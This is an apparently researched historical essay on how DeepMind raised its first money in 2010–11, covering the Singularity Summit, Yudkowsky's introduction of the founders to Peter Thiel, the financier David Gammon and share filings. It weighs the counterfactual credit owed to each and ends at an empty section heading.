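# The 2010 Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first investors

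## DeepMind's founders, the Singularity Institute and the question of credit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can. The company had nothing to sell, so investors funded it until Google bought it in early 2014 for about £400 million.

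DeepMind's first large investor was Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, Luke Nosek and others. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel in August 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference that a small Californian non-profit, the Singularity Institute, ran with Thiel's backing. By then the Institute's staff saw advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, yet the Institute helped to bring money to a company that meant to build AGI. Some people give it, and especially its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a share of the credit or the blame. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, for instance, cites as an example of Yudkowsky's influence that he "played a role in introducing" DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The introduction matters less if DeepMind would have found the money anyway, because it would then explain little beyond who the investors were.

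### The founders

*The Infinity Machine* (2026), by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, is the fullest account of Hassabis's life. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' publicity page for the book, Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for over thirty hours and also drew on his critics, including Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis. The book still relies heavily on Hassabis's own memory.

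Hassabis grew up in north London without much money and by twelve or thirteen was the second-best chess player in the world for his age. At 17, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a short profile by the research centre LCFI, he designed and programmed Theme Park, a computer game that sold millions of copies. His boss then offered him a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to skip university, Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis turned it down and went to Cambridge to study computer science.

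Hassabis left Cambridge in 1997, worked for someone else for a year and then started his own games company, Elixir Studios, which tried to put early AI into its games. London had almost no venture capital at the time. One self-described venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. Elixir still found backers. Mallaby thinks the company failed because Hassabis demanded more of the technology than his engineers could deliver. In 2005, by the Academy of Achievement's account, he sold the rights to his games, liquidated Elixir and began a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL), which he finished in 2009. The journal *Science* named his research on memory and imagination one of its ten breakthroughs of 2007.

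In 2010, Hassabis had one hit game, one failed company and a real scientific reputation. This respectable record counts against the idea that he could only have raised money from enthusiasts. However, his earlier backers had funded games, which have release dates, rather than open-ended research.

Legg is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. He told TIME that during those years, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

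His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, studies AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI combines two older theories. Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by weighing every computable explanation of it, with simpler explanations counting for more. Sequential decision theory then uses those predictions to pick the actions with the best expected result. Nobody can build such an agent, because it would need infinite computing power, but Legg used it to define intelligence formally and to ask how close a real program could come. According to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of the thesis defence, he showed that no simple algorithm can be an extremely powerful predictor. Complex algorithms that are extremely powerful predictors do exist, but nobody can prove that any particular algorithm is one of them. The last part of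 the thesis discusses whether highly intelligent machines might exist in the foreseeable future and what that would mean.

After finishing his doctorate, Legg won a $10,000 prize in the name of the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Oxford Martin School's notice for the seminar *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). He therefore had a connection to the Institute's circle about two years before the Summit. He then took a research post at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit and met Hassabis at UCL in 2009.

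Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that a 2009 speech by Legg on the coming of superintelligence "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He probably meant Legg's talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. David Wood (2009) wrote down its argument two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second), researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how brains learn from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. He expected that nobody would by then have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning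 AI that stays safe for people however intelligent it becomes.

"Caused" is surely too strong, since by Mallaby's own account Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens. The lecture does show that Legg brought a timetable and a worry to the partnership.

The third founder, Suleyman, was a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist. He later pushed harder than the other two for an ethics and safety board at Google, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong reviewing Mallaby's biography.

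Hassabis and Legg both had academic careers open to them, and a university would have been the obvious home for research this far from a product. *The Infinity Man*, another review of the biography, quotes Hassabis's explanation that a company was the best way to get the mission off the ground and that academia would not have given him the resources. Choosing a company meant raising money from investors instead of applying for grants. The academics judging grant applications would mostly have thought AGI a waste of money, but a company could go to one rich person who disagreed with them.

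### The Singularity Institute and Thiel's money

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. The "singularity" is the moment when machines become able to improve their own intelligence and quickly surpass human intelligence, and the founders wanted to bring it about. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it began work on a programming language for building such an AI, but it dropped the project two years later.

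Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Institute's stated purpose changed more slowly. On its tax forms from 2007, the purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and to foster a community of researchers. In 2010, the year of the Summit, the Institute put the theory of safe AI first on the forms and added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. It did not give up most of its public outreach for mathematical research on safety until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2010, people who wanted to build AGI and people who feared it still mixed freely there, and many of them did both.

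Thiel's support began in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. He joined the Institute's board of advisors in February 2006, and he and later his foundation kept donating until 2015. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. The Institute held others in 2007, 2008 and 2009 before the one in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010. Thiel had been funding this circle for more than four years when Hassabis and Legg spoke there. Jaan Tallinn, who later invested in DeepMind, was also part of that circle.

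### A talk in 2000

Yudkowsky began influencing Legg a decade before the Summit. One of Legg's American employers was Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind was trying to build what Goertzel called "real AI". Yudkowsky gave a talk there in 2000, and Legg has credited it with making him take superintelligence seriously. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, and Goertzel's *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) describes the misery of taking it into bankruptcy a week later. Legg and Goertzel later popularised the term AGI, and Goertzel was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010.

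This talk and the introduction to Thiel both connect Yudkowsky to DeepMind, but they are different kinds of influence, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The talk may have helped lead Legg to found an AGI company and to worry about what such a company might produce. The introduction came when he and Hassabis had already decided to start one and needed money. A reader could accept that Yudkowsky shaped Legg's thinking and still believe that the founders would have raised their money without him, or the reverse.

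Even the intellectual debt is hard to measure. Legg traces his forecast to Kurzweil's book, which many engineers read around then, so he might have reached much the same view without the talk. The debt is also only Legg's. Mallaby writes, in a line the LessWrong review quotes, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

### The standing of AGI around 2010

On the company's own podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), Legg said that ten or twelve years earlier the whole notion of AGI was "lunatic fringe", and that researchers in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. Some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. He also told TIME that he used to bring up AGI in job interviews to see how candidates reacted, because many people found it "completely bonkers".

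Later events have made this man look good, so accounts from the time are worth more than his memories. Courtney Boyd Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence*, for Forbes, that more than 800 people attended the October 2009 Summit in New York, at $498 for a weekend ticket, and heard Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. The audience was unusually receptive to bold forecasts, but when one speaker, Itamar Arel, argued that AGI was perhaps ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most of the room disagreed, according to a blogger for Discover magazine who was there.

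"Lunatic fringe" is a slight overstatement. Legg had a doctorate on superintelligence from a recognised university and a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. In March 2010 the Oxford Martin School, part of Oxford University, invited him to lecture on what AGI builders could learn from the brain. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned Friendly AI in its December 2009 edition. By then a scientist could talk about AGI in public without losing their job, but would not win over many colleagues.

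Venture funds normally have to return money to their backers within about ten years, so an investor could believe that AGI was possible, even likely, and still see no way to profit from it in time. DeepMind needed an investor who either expected AGI much sooner than the audience in New York did or was willing to pay for the research without knowing what the product would be.

### How a venture round works

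Start-ups raise money by selling new shares in successive rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on.

Suppose the founders of a company hold 600,000 ordinary shares and want to raise £1 million. An investor offers £2.50 a share, so the company issues 400,000 new shares. This investor buys 320,000 of them for £800,000, and someone else buys the other 80,000 at the same price. The investor who set the price and put in most of the money is the *lead investor*. The other investor only had to decide whether to join on the lead's terms, which is far easier, so finding a lead is usually the hard part. The company now has a million shares, and the founders own 60% of them. Its *post-money valuation* is the share price times the total number of shares, or £2.5 million.

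The new shares are normally *preferred shares*, which carry rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack, most commonly the right to be paid first in a sale. If the company sells for only £1.2 million, the investors recover their £1 million and the founders split £200,000, despite owning 60% of the shares. If it sells for £10 million, the investors do better to convert their shares into ordinary ones and take 40%. The post-money valuation applies the preferred share price to every share, so it tends to overstate what a young company is worth.

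The share price determines how much of the company the founders keep. If the lead investor had offered £1.25 a share, they would have had to sell 800,000 shares to raise the same £1 million, and their own stake would have been 43%, no longer a majority. Later funding rounds reduce their stake further. Outsiders can check some of this for DeepMind because British companies had to file an annual return listing their shares and shareholders with Companies House, the public register.

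### Three questions about the introductions

"Did the introductions matter?" is too loose a question to answer. It contains three:

1. Would DeepMind have found funding at all without them?
2. If so, how much later?
3. On what terms would it have found the money, and from whom?

Each question is about a *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the introductions. The answers can differ. DeepMind might have been certain to find a backer anyway, but a year later and at half the price.

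Credit depends largely on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing, and this must be judged separately for the person who made an introduction and the investor who received it. Thiel may have been close to irreplaceable as an investor, while plenty of people could have put Hassabis in touch with him. In that case, DeepMind owed a great deal to Thiel and rather little to the Singularity Institute.

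On the first question, Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up so far from a product. That is a strong claim, since most other investors were never asked, and his main source is the man who was raising the money. Timing may matter nearly as much, since founders with no revenue can wait only so long before they take other jobs. As for terms, who invests early can affect more than the share price. In Mallaby's account, Elon Musk, who also invested in DeepMind, got to know Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both.

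## David Gammon and the search for money before the Summit

Before Thiel's fund invested, the founders seem to have had one serious prospect, a British financier named David Gammon. On his podcast, Ferriss paraphrased to Mallaby a passage from Mallaby's book that describes Gammon as the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor. Gammon invested, as did at least one other private backer, so Mallaby's remark that there was "no plan B" is too strong if it means that nobody else would invest, though it may still be right if it means that nobody else would invest enough.

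### The refusals

Hassabis later recalled that "finding initial funding for this was very hard," according to Tremendous, a blog by an angel investor (someone who invests their own money in young companies). The blogger gives no source for the quotation. He writes that Hassabis pitched countless investors and almost all said no, but he doesn't name any of them.

He then lists four reasons to refuse: DeepMind had no product, no revenue, no path to revenue and a founder without experience. He came up with these reasons himself in 2026, and he admits that he would have passed too. The first three fit what we know of the company and probably did put investors off. The fourth is wrong, since Hassabis had run Elixir Studios for about seven years. That company ended in liquidation, which may have worried investors who looked into his record more than a lack of experience would have.

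DeepMind's goal was another obstacle to raising money. Hassabis proposed to build intelligence by combining reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with deep learning, which uses neural networks. A prominent AI researcher told him this was "just nonsense", according to The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article that retells parts of Mallaby's book. That remark, like Legg's stories about colleagues rolling their eyes, was a scientist's opinion rather than an investor's refusal. But investors who cannot judge a technical claim usually ask someone who can, and in 2010 most experts would have told them something similar. Even a fund willing to wait ten years for revenue would have had to overrule its advisers.

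Being in London made it harder to raise money, because the city had few venture funds and a founder could exhaust them quickly. The newsletter Millicosm's *Book review* says that Mallaby treats London as a hopeless place to start such a company, and that Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for seed capital (a company's first outside money). If most of the early refusals came from London, they are weak evidence of what Californian investors would have said.

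### Gammon and his family

Gammon spent 17 years in investment banking and then founded Rockspring, a family-owned company that invests in start-ups. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *David Gammon HonFREng*, Rockspring has backed 32 start-ups since 2002, mostly in Britain. It prefers companies with strong technical knowledge or intellectual property, and one of its investments was a four-person start-up with no revenue. DeepMind was an odd investment for a venture fund but not so far from Rockspring's usual business.

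Gammon's motives were unusual. "There's a deeply religious aspect to AGI," he told Mallaby, and he described the work as finding "God's algorithm". Mallaby thinks these motives made Gammon open to an unusual bet. If so, he was nearly as rare as Thiel, and his interest is weak evidence that other British investors would have followed. But his portfolio also included companies that an investor could back without any religious motive. IQ Capital, a venture capital firm, lists Audio Analytic, Thought Machine and Faculty Science among the companies that Rockspring funded and advised. Gammon may have been an experienced technology investor whose beliefs made him willing to go further than usual.

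Gammon told the founders in 2010 that he was ready to invest, but that they would first have to pitch at his home to his wife, an artist, and their three teenage sons. He warned Hassabis that the youngest, Cameron, would not vote for the investment unless Hassabis could explain the idea to him. Hassabis and Suleyman went, and the family voted unanimously to invest.

Mallaby writes that if the founders had refused to humour "wacky investors", they might not have raised any capital. Hassabis told him, "I couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon", and then complained that he, a serious scientist, had had to pitch to a fourteen-year-old.

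That tribute deserves some weight, because Hassabis credits a man few people have heard of, in an anecdote he plainly finds embarrassing. He could have told a neater story in which everyone refused until a famous Californian billionaire saw the point. It is less clear why Gammon's help was so necessary, since he invested much less than Founders Fund. An early promise of money may have made the founders' next conversations easier. As a former banker, Gammon could also have helped them set up a company and sell its shares.

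### Dates and amounts

Nobody bought shares in DeepMind before the Summit, because the company did not yet exist. It began five weeks afterwards, on 23 September 2010, under the placeholder name Friars 2022 Limited. Companies House's *Filing history for DeepMind Technologies Limited* records that the founders renamed it on 15 November and issued shares on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011. In August, they could have had promises of investment, and perhaps loans or savings.

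Gammon became a director on 23 February 2011, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DeepMind Technologies Limited*. DeepMind made its second issue of shares two days later, so he may well have bought his shares then, about two months after Founders Fund invested. But the filings don't show who bought shares on which date, and he could equally have bought his in December and become a director later.

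Angel investors often promise money on condition that the company raises the rest of the round elsewhere, since a small investment is usually wasted if the company runs out of cash six months later. If Gammon was waiting for a larger investor, DeepMind could not have relied on his money without Thiel or a similar investor. If he would have invested in the summer of 2010 regardless, the founders had a real but modest alternative. The story of the family vote favours the second reading, because Gammon's only condition in it had nothing to do with other investors. But the story was told more than a decade later, and people tend to leave routine conditions out of a good anecdote.

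Gammon left the board on 23 December 2011. Five days later the company issued more shares, and in January 2012 it registered Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn as directors. Small early investors commonly give up their seats when a company raises its next round, so his departure is not evidence of a quarrel. Cambridge Angels' profile *David Gammon*, written after the sale to Google, still lists his term at DeepMind among his achievements.

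The accounts give a rough idea of how much the small backers paid. When a British company sells a share for more than its nominal value, it records the excess as *share premium*. If a share with a nominal value of 1p sells for £1, the premium is 99p. DeepMind's accounts to 30 September 2011 show a total share premium of £1,986,176. Preferred shares account for about £1.71 million of the money raised, which leaves a little over a quarter of a million pounds. This probably came from people who bought ordinary shares in December or February, because the company issued no other shares before the accounts closed. They may have paid slightly more, because companies can deduct the cost of issuing shares from the premium.

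Humayun Sheikh, who now runs the AI company Fetch.ai, was one of DeepMind's small shareholders. In 2011 he held 43,750 of its 3,386,754 shares, or about 1.3%, according to Future Sharks' *Early investors say DeepMind would have failed without Google*. The article calls him the company's "founding investor", which is a fair description of someone who invested in the first year or so, but misleading if it suggests that his money got the company started.

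The annual return does not give the price each holder paid, so Sheikh's outlay can only be estimated. The Breakdown says Founders Fund received nearly half the company. If preferred shares made up about half the total, they cost roughly £1 each, and Sheikh's holding would have cost about £45,000 at that price. He probably paid less, because ordinary shares usually sell for less than preferred ones. Either way, other people must have paid more than £200,000 for ordinary shares.

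Gammon is the obvious candidate for the source of much of the money, though some of it may not have been his own. According to Cambridge Angels, Rockspring has a subsidiary, Rockspring Nominees, that holds shares on behalf of Rockspring, family and friends. If Gammon used it for DeepMind, he may have invested several people's savings. He may also have bought preferred shares alongside Founders Fund, in which case DeepMind had more small backers than the well-known stories mention.

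### How far to trust "almost everyone refused"

Successful founders have an incentive to exaggerate how often investors turned them down, because refusals make the founder look determined and the eventual investor look wise. Both may repeat the story for years, and the investors who refused seldom correct it. Some have forgotten the meeting, and the rest have little to gain from reminding people that they missed DeepMind. Hassabis is also unusually good at getting people to believe him. The AI researcher David Silver told Mallaby that colleagues called this his "Jedi mind trick". This skill would have helped him find a backer, but it is also a reason to treat his account with caution.

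Still, the claim that most investors refused is probably true. Most investors refuse most start-ups, including many that later do well, so a company with no product is unlikely to have been an exception. Because refusals are so common and a company needs only one lead investor, they are weak evidence of whether DeepMind was close to failure.

How bad the refusals were for DeepMind depends more on the reasons behind them than on their number. If each investor had a 3% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one yes after 50 pitches would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The founders would probably have got their money even though nearly everyone refused. But investors' decisions are not independent. If they all refuse because there is no product, or because they all consult the same sceptical professors, the fifty-first will probably refuse as well.

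The evidence here favours Hassabis. DeepMind had no product, no revenue and an unfashionable goal. Every conventional fund would have noticed these problems, and more meetings would not have solved them. Gammon and Thiel, the two backers whose motives we know something about, both had unusual reasons for saying yes.

Mallaby overstates the case when he attributes the high price of Thiel's money to there being "no other capital available". Gammon's family had voted to invest, and Sheikh and perhaps others bought shares within months. Their purchases might have depended on Thiel's larger investment, but it is hard to believe that all of this money would have vanished without it. "No other capital on that scale" would be easier to defend. *Book review*, the LessWrong post on the biography, concludes that DeepMind had adequate funding at its founding and only later ran into uncomfortable constraints.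 That reasonably describes the company after Founders Fund had paid, but it does not show that the founders could have raised enough without Founders Fund.

### What small backers could have paid for

A quarter of a million pounds would have been enough to start work. If each person cost £50,000 a year in salary and overheads, it would have paid for the three founders and two researchers for one year. The founders could have made the money last longer by paying themselves less or by keeping university jobs.

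A year's money for five people would not have paid for the DeepMind that Google bought. The company's main selling point to later investors was a system that learned to play old Atari games from only the pixels and the score, and according to the Breakdown, DeepMind was pitching this in 2013. The money would have run out well before then. The company would also have struggled to hire, because good researchers had safer jobs elsewhere and a company with twelve months of cash could promise them very little.

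To raise as much as the preferred shares brought in, the founders would have needed about six more groups of small backers like the one they found. They might have managed it, because Gammon had connections among wealthy technology investors, and one respected person's decision to invest often persuades others. But each new backer would have meant more of the kind of meetings Hassabis already resented, and the search could easily have taken another year.

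The founders would more likely have promised a product. Hassabis knew how to sell games, and Gammon, who has served as chairman of the games company Frontier Developments, would have understood the business. A small AI company making characters for games, or tools for other developers, would have been much easier to explain to British investors in 2010. It might have survived long enough to return to AGI. It would also have been a lot like Elixir, where Hassabis had already tried to pay for ambitious AI by selling games.

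## Peter Thiel: the introduction at the Summit

In 2010 DeepMind's business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced for the university's business school, Hassabis recalled that British venture capitalists were "quite confused" by this plan. Legg has said they needed a backer who was rich enough not to worry about a few million, fond of very ambitious projects, and contrarian enough to ignore all the professors who would advise against investing.

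Thiel fitted this description better than almost anyone. He had made his fortune as a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, and he already gave money to the Singularity Institute. According to *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of modern AI by the journalist Cade Metz, the founders went to the Summit to meet him. They had picked their investor before looking for a way to meet him, so they would probably have tried another way if this one had failed.

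### Two talks in San Francisco

Unlike Hassabis, Legg already knew people in the Institute's circle. According to Millicosm's *Book review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit, and Hassabis probably owed his speaking slot to Legg as well. As a published neuroscientist, though, he would not have looked out of place. The speakers included Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky, but also the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, the parrot researcher Irene Pepperberg and James Randi, a magician who spent much of his career exposing psychics.

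In *DeepMind and Google*, the journalist Hodson describes Hassabis walking to the podium like a man trying to control his nerves. Hassabis said he would talk about different approaches to building something, stalled, and then said "AGI". Hodson thinks it was as if Hassabis had just realised he was stating his ambition out loud, but it may only have been a pause, and few audiences were less likely to laugh at the word.

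DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) lists the talk as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Systems neuroscience studies how the brain's circuits and regions work together. Hassabis placed his approach between two others. Some researchers ignored the brain and tried to write intelligence down as rules, while others hoped to copy the brain almost cell by cell. He proposed to work out the brain's methods, such as how it stores memories or keeps track of places, and then write programs that use similar methods on ordinary computers.

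Legg talked about how to measure intelligence. He and Hutter had defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had put the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment such as a game or a maze, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could produce, so an agent that plays chess brilliantly but fails at everything else gets a low score. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment, but a researcher can estimate it by testing the agent on a large random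 sample of environments.

In their talks, Hassabis and Legg together answered two questions a careful investor might ask a research company: how it plans to reach its goal, and how anyone will know whether it is getting closer. But none of the accounts describes Thiel deciding anything because of what they said. The talks helped DeepMind raise money mainly because Thiel invited speakers to a party at his house.

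### One minute with Thiel

Hassabis expected to have "literally one minute" with Thiel at the party, according to a long summary of Mallaby's book on tianpan.co (2026). Plenty of other guests had ideas to sell. Hassabis had read everything he could find about Thiel and learned that Thiel had played chess as a junior, so he decided to open with chess and bring up the company later.

Yudkowsky made the introduction. In Millicosm's account, taken from Mallaby, Legg first introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky then introduced both men to Thiel. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction.

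Hassabis then asked Thiel why chess was such a remarkable game, and offered his own answer, the tension between the bishop and the knight. Players usually count each piece as worth about three pawns, but the two move differently. A bishop can cross the board in one move but can never leave the colour of square it started on. A knight moves only a short distance, but it jumps over other pieces and can eventually reach any square. Blocked pawns tend to favour the knight, and open lines the bishop. When one player trades a bishop for a knight, the two sides have material of equal value but different strengths, so each player tries to steer the game towards positions that suit their own piece.

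Thiel had been a nationally ranked junior, and chess books have whole chapters on bishops against knights, so tianpan.co's claim that he had never thought about chess in quite those terms is hard to believe. More likely, he learned from the remark that Hassabis was a strong player who had thought about what makes a game work, and it must have been a relief from the other guests' pitches. Thiel invited the founders to come back the next day and tell him about their company.

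It isn't certain whether Suleyman went to the party. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which retells a New York Times story, reports that Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman. Millicosm mentions only Hassabis and Legg as the people Yudkowsky introduced. Suleyman may have missed the party and joined them for the pitch, or the Business Insider article may just be listing the company's founders.

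### How long Thiel took to decide

Hassabis said in a 2017 talk, quoted by Business Insider, that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". In Metz's book, however, Thiel wondered during the pitch whether the project was too ambitious, and the founders spent the following weeks talking to him and his partners at Founders Fund. By the end, Thiel's main objection was that the company would be in London, where he could not easily keep an eye on it.

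The two versions are closer than they look. In the same talk, Hassabis also said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought of Silicon Valley's power as almost mythical, and that the founders "eventually" convinced him there were good reasons to be in London. While Thiel still needed convincing about the location, he had not finished deciding. He may well have told them at the first meeting that he wanted to invest, then taken weeks to decide whether he would do it on terms they could accept.

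DeepMind's location in London was a serious obstacle. Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, according to tianpan.co, and another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography reports that Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. Hassabis answered that London gave him access to scientists from all over Europe, whom few technology companies were then competing to hire. He also wanted some distance from investors who expected a new product every few months.

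The dates fit a slow decision by Thiel better than a quick one. The Summit ended on 15 August 2010. The founders registered their company on 23 September and issued its first shares on 22 December. Lawyers would have needed some of those four months to draft the contracts even if Thiel had agreed immediately. But if he had settled everything in mid-August, the founders would have had little reason to wait until late September to register a company, which takes a day or two in Britain and costs very little.

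### How many witnesses there are

The published accounts agree on the main events. Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house around the time of the Summit, talked to him about chess instead of the company, and got a proper meeting the next day. But these accounts come from very few people. Metz was one of the reporters on the New York Times story that Business Insider retells, so his book and that story are not independent. The tianpan.co summary and the reviews depend on Mallaby, who depends heavily on Hassabis. Few people could have seen the conversation, and the details about the bishop and the knight go back to Hassabis, who has told the story many times. In 2019 DeepMind advertised an interview in which he would explain how his love of chess had helped him get funding.

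The story of how Hassabis met Thiel shows some signs of having been embellished in retelling. Hassabis told the Times, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year". A year before the party was August 2009, more than two months before Legg gave the London lecture that, according to Mallaby, led to DeepMind's founding. Hassabis may have picked out Thiel that early, but according to tianpan.co he spent months on his opening line, which fits the dates more easily. He probably did prepare carefully and rounded the time up.

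Some retellings also leave out the Institute. Business Insider starts at the party and mentions neither the Summit nor Yudkowsky. The tianpan.co version also omits Yudkowsky and sets the Summit at Thiel's mansion, although Hodson puts it in a conference hall on the edge of San Francisco Bay. Hassabis made clever use of chess only after someone had let him into Thiel's house, but a reader of these versions would conclude that chess got him to Thiel.

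The evidence that Yudkowsky played a part is stronger than his absence from these versions suggests. Mallaby and Hagey both include his role, and the Institute's people have no obvious reason to invent it, since they later regretted helping DeepMind. They could still overrate its importance, as people do with things they feel guilty about. None of the accounts includes what Yudkowsky said to Thiel, so he may have recommended the founders warmly or just told Thiel their names.

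### Why Thiel was interested

Chess got Hassabis the second meeting with Thiel, but it probably did little more to win the investment. Thiel must have met many good chess players without giving them money. Still, chess gave him some evidence of Hassabis's ability. As a former junior player, Thiel would have understood better than most investors how rare Hassabis's childhood ranking was.

His taste for unpopular ideas mattered more. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few other people would have done it. When everyone can see that an idea is good, investors bid up the price, and the returns are ordinary even if the company succeeds. A stake in a good idea that most people think is mad is cheap. For Thiel, expert opinion that would have scared off a normal fund was therefore almost a reason to invest. His later behaviour suggests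 that this preference was sincere, because by late 2012 he had gone off the investment partly on the grounds that AI had become too mainstream.

Most ideas that experts call mad are mad, so Thiel needed some reason to think this one was different. He had been hearing about advanced AI for years. A news story about the 2007 Summit, reposted by Chess Daily News, describes him as one of the event's main backers and quotes him on the technology, which he thought could lead to an Orwellian state or to a world with more accountability and transparency. This shows that he was already willing to talk about the subject in public in 2007. When Hassabis and Legg said "AGI" to him three years later, they didn't have to explain what it was or persuade him that sane people worked on it.

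The quotation also suggests that Thiel had opinions of his own and had not just adopted the Institute's. He worried about what people would do with powerful AI, while Yudkowsky mainly feared that a superintelligence would do terrible things even if nobody meant it to. Someone with Thiel's worry could reasonably want a company he trusted to build AGI before anyone else, but Yudkowsky's fear would be a reason to ask first how the company planned to keep it under control.

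Thiel gave Mallaby another reason. He said that founders with a mission tend to have one company in them, and that for Hassabis it was always going to be one that built AGI. Mallaby explained to Ferriss that venture capitalists like such people because they don't give up. Thiel gave this reason after DeepMind had become famous, so hindsight may have influenced him. The evidence in 2010 was also rather mixed, because Hassabis had already founded one company, which made games and failed. But he had then gone back to university for a doctorate to learn how the brain works, and Thiel could have reasoned that someone who did that would not drop the subject when money ran short.

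### Other ways to reach him

The Institute gave the founders a place on the programme, a way into the party and an introduction there. They could have replaced some of these much more easily than others.

The introduction at the party was the easiest step to replace. Hassabis was a speaker and had come to San Francisco to meet Thiel, who was hosting, so he could have walked up to him. Someone else from the Institute, or any guest who knew both Legg and Thiel, could also have introduced them. Yudkowsky may have added some credibility, since Thiel was already funding his work and might have assumed that anyone he brought over was serious about AI. That could have gotten Hassabis a slightly more patient hearing, but it probably didn't decide whether Thiel invested, since Thiel then heard a full pitch and spent weeks thinking about it.

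They could have attended the Summit without speaking at it. If tickets cost about as much as they had in New York the year before, they were expensive for two academics but not for people trying to start a company. A ticket would have put them in the same building as Thiel and hundreds of other people, but it probably would not have got them into his house. Even without a talk, Legg might have got them invited there through Goertzel, whom he had known for a decade. But Goertzel was part of the same circle, so this would only have changed which member of it deserved the credit.

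Outside that circle, the founders seem to have had no good way to reach an investor like Thiel. They could have written to Founders Fund, but a message from three unknown people in London with a plan to solve intelligence might easily have gone unanswered. They might have done better with Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the fund, who according to Mallaby was looking for another founder like Elon Musk in 2010 and had already made a few unusual investments. But there is no sign that they knew this before they met Thiel. Hassabis also had contacts in games and neuroscience, though these had not yet led him to anyone like Thiel.

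The best evidence that Hassabis had only weak alternatives for reaching Thiel is how long he prepared. Even a few months, rather than a year, is a lot of work for one minute of conversation, and he would hardly have bothered if a friend could have got him an hour in Thiel's office. But it also shows how determined he was. If the Institute had not invited Legg in 2010, Hassabis would probably have kept looking for a way to reach Thiel, and he might have found one within a year or so, perhaps at the next Summit.

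All of this assumes that Thiel would have been just as interested if the founders had reached him some other way. He probably would have been if Yudkowsky had merely stayed at home that evening, but it is much less clear that he would have been if the Institute had never existed. Hagey traces much of Thiel's early involvement with AI to his relationship with Yudkowsky, and Thiel had spent years paying for conferences at which serious people discussed AGI. Without that relationship and those conferences, he would still have been rich, contrarian and good at chess, but he might have reacted to the founders' plan much as the British investors did.

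## Luke Nosek and Founders Fund: the decision and the terms of the first round

Thiel's interest in August 2010 did not commit Founders Fund to investing. The fund invested other people's money as well as his, its partners disliked the idea of backing a company in London, and one of them would have to look after the investment for years. In Mallaby's account, Luke Nosek, a partner who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, got DeepMind past these obstacles.

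### Another Elon Musk

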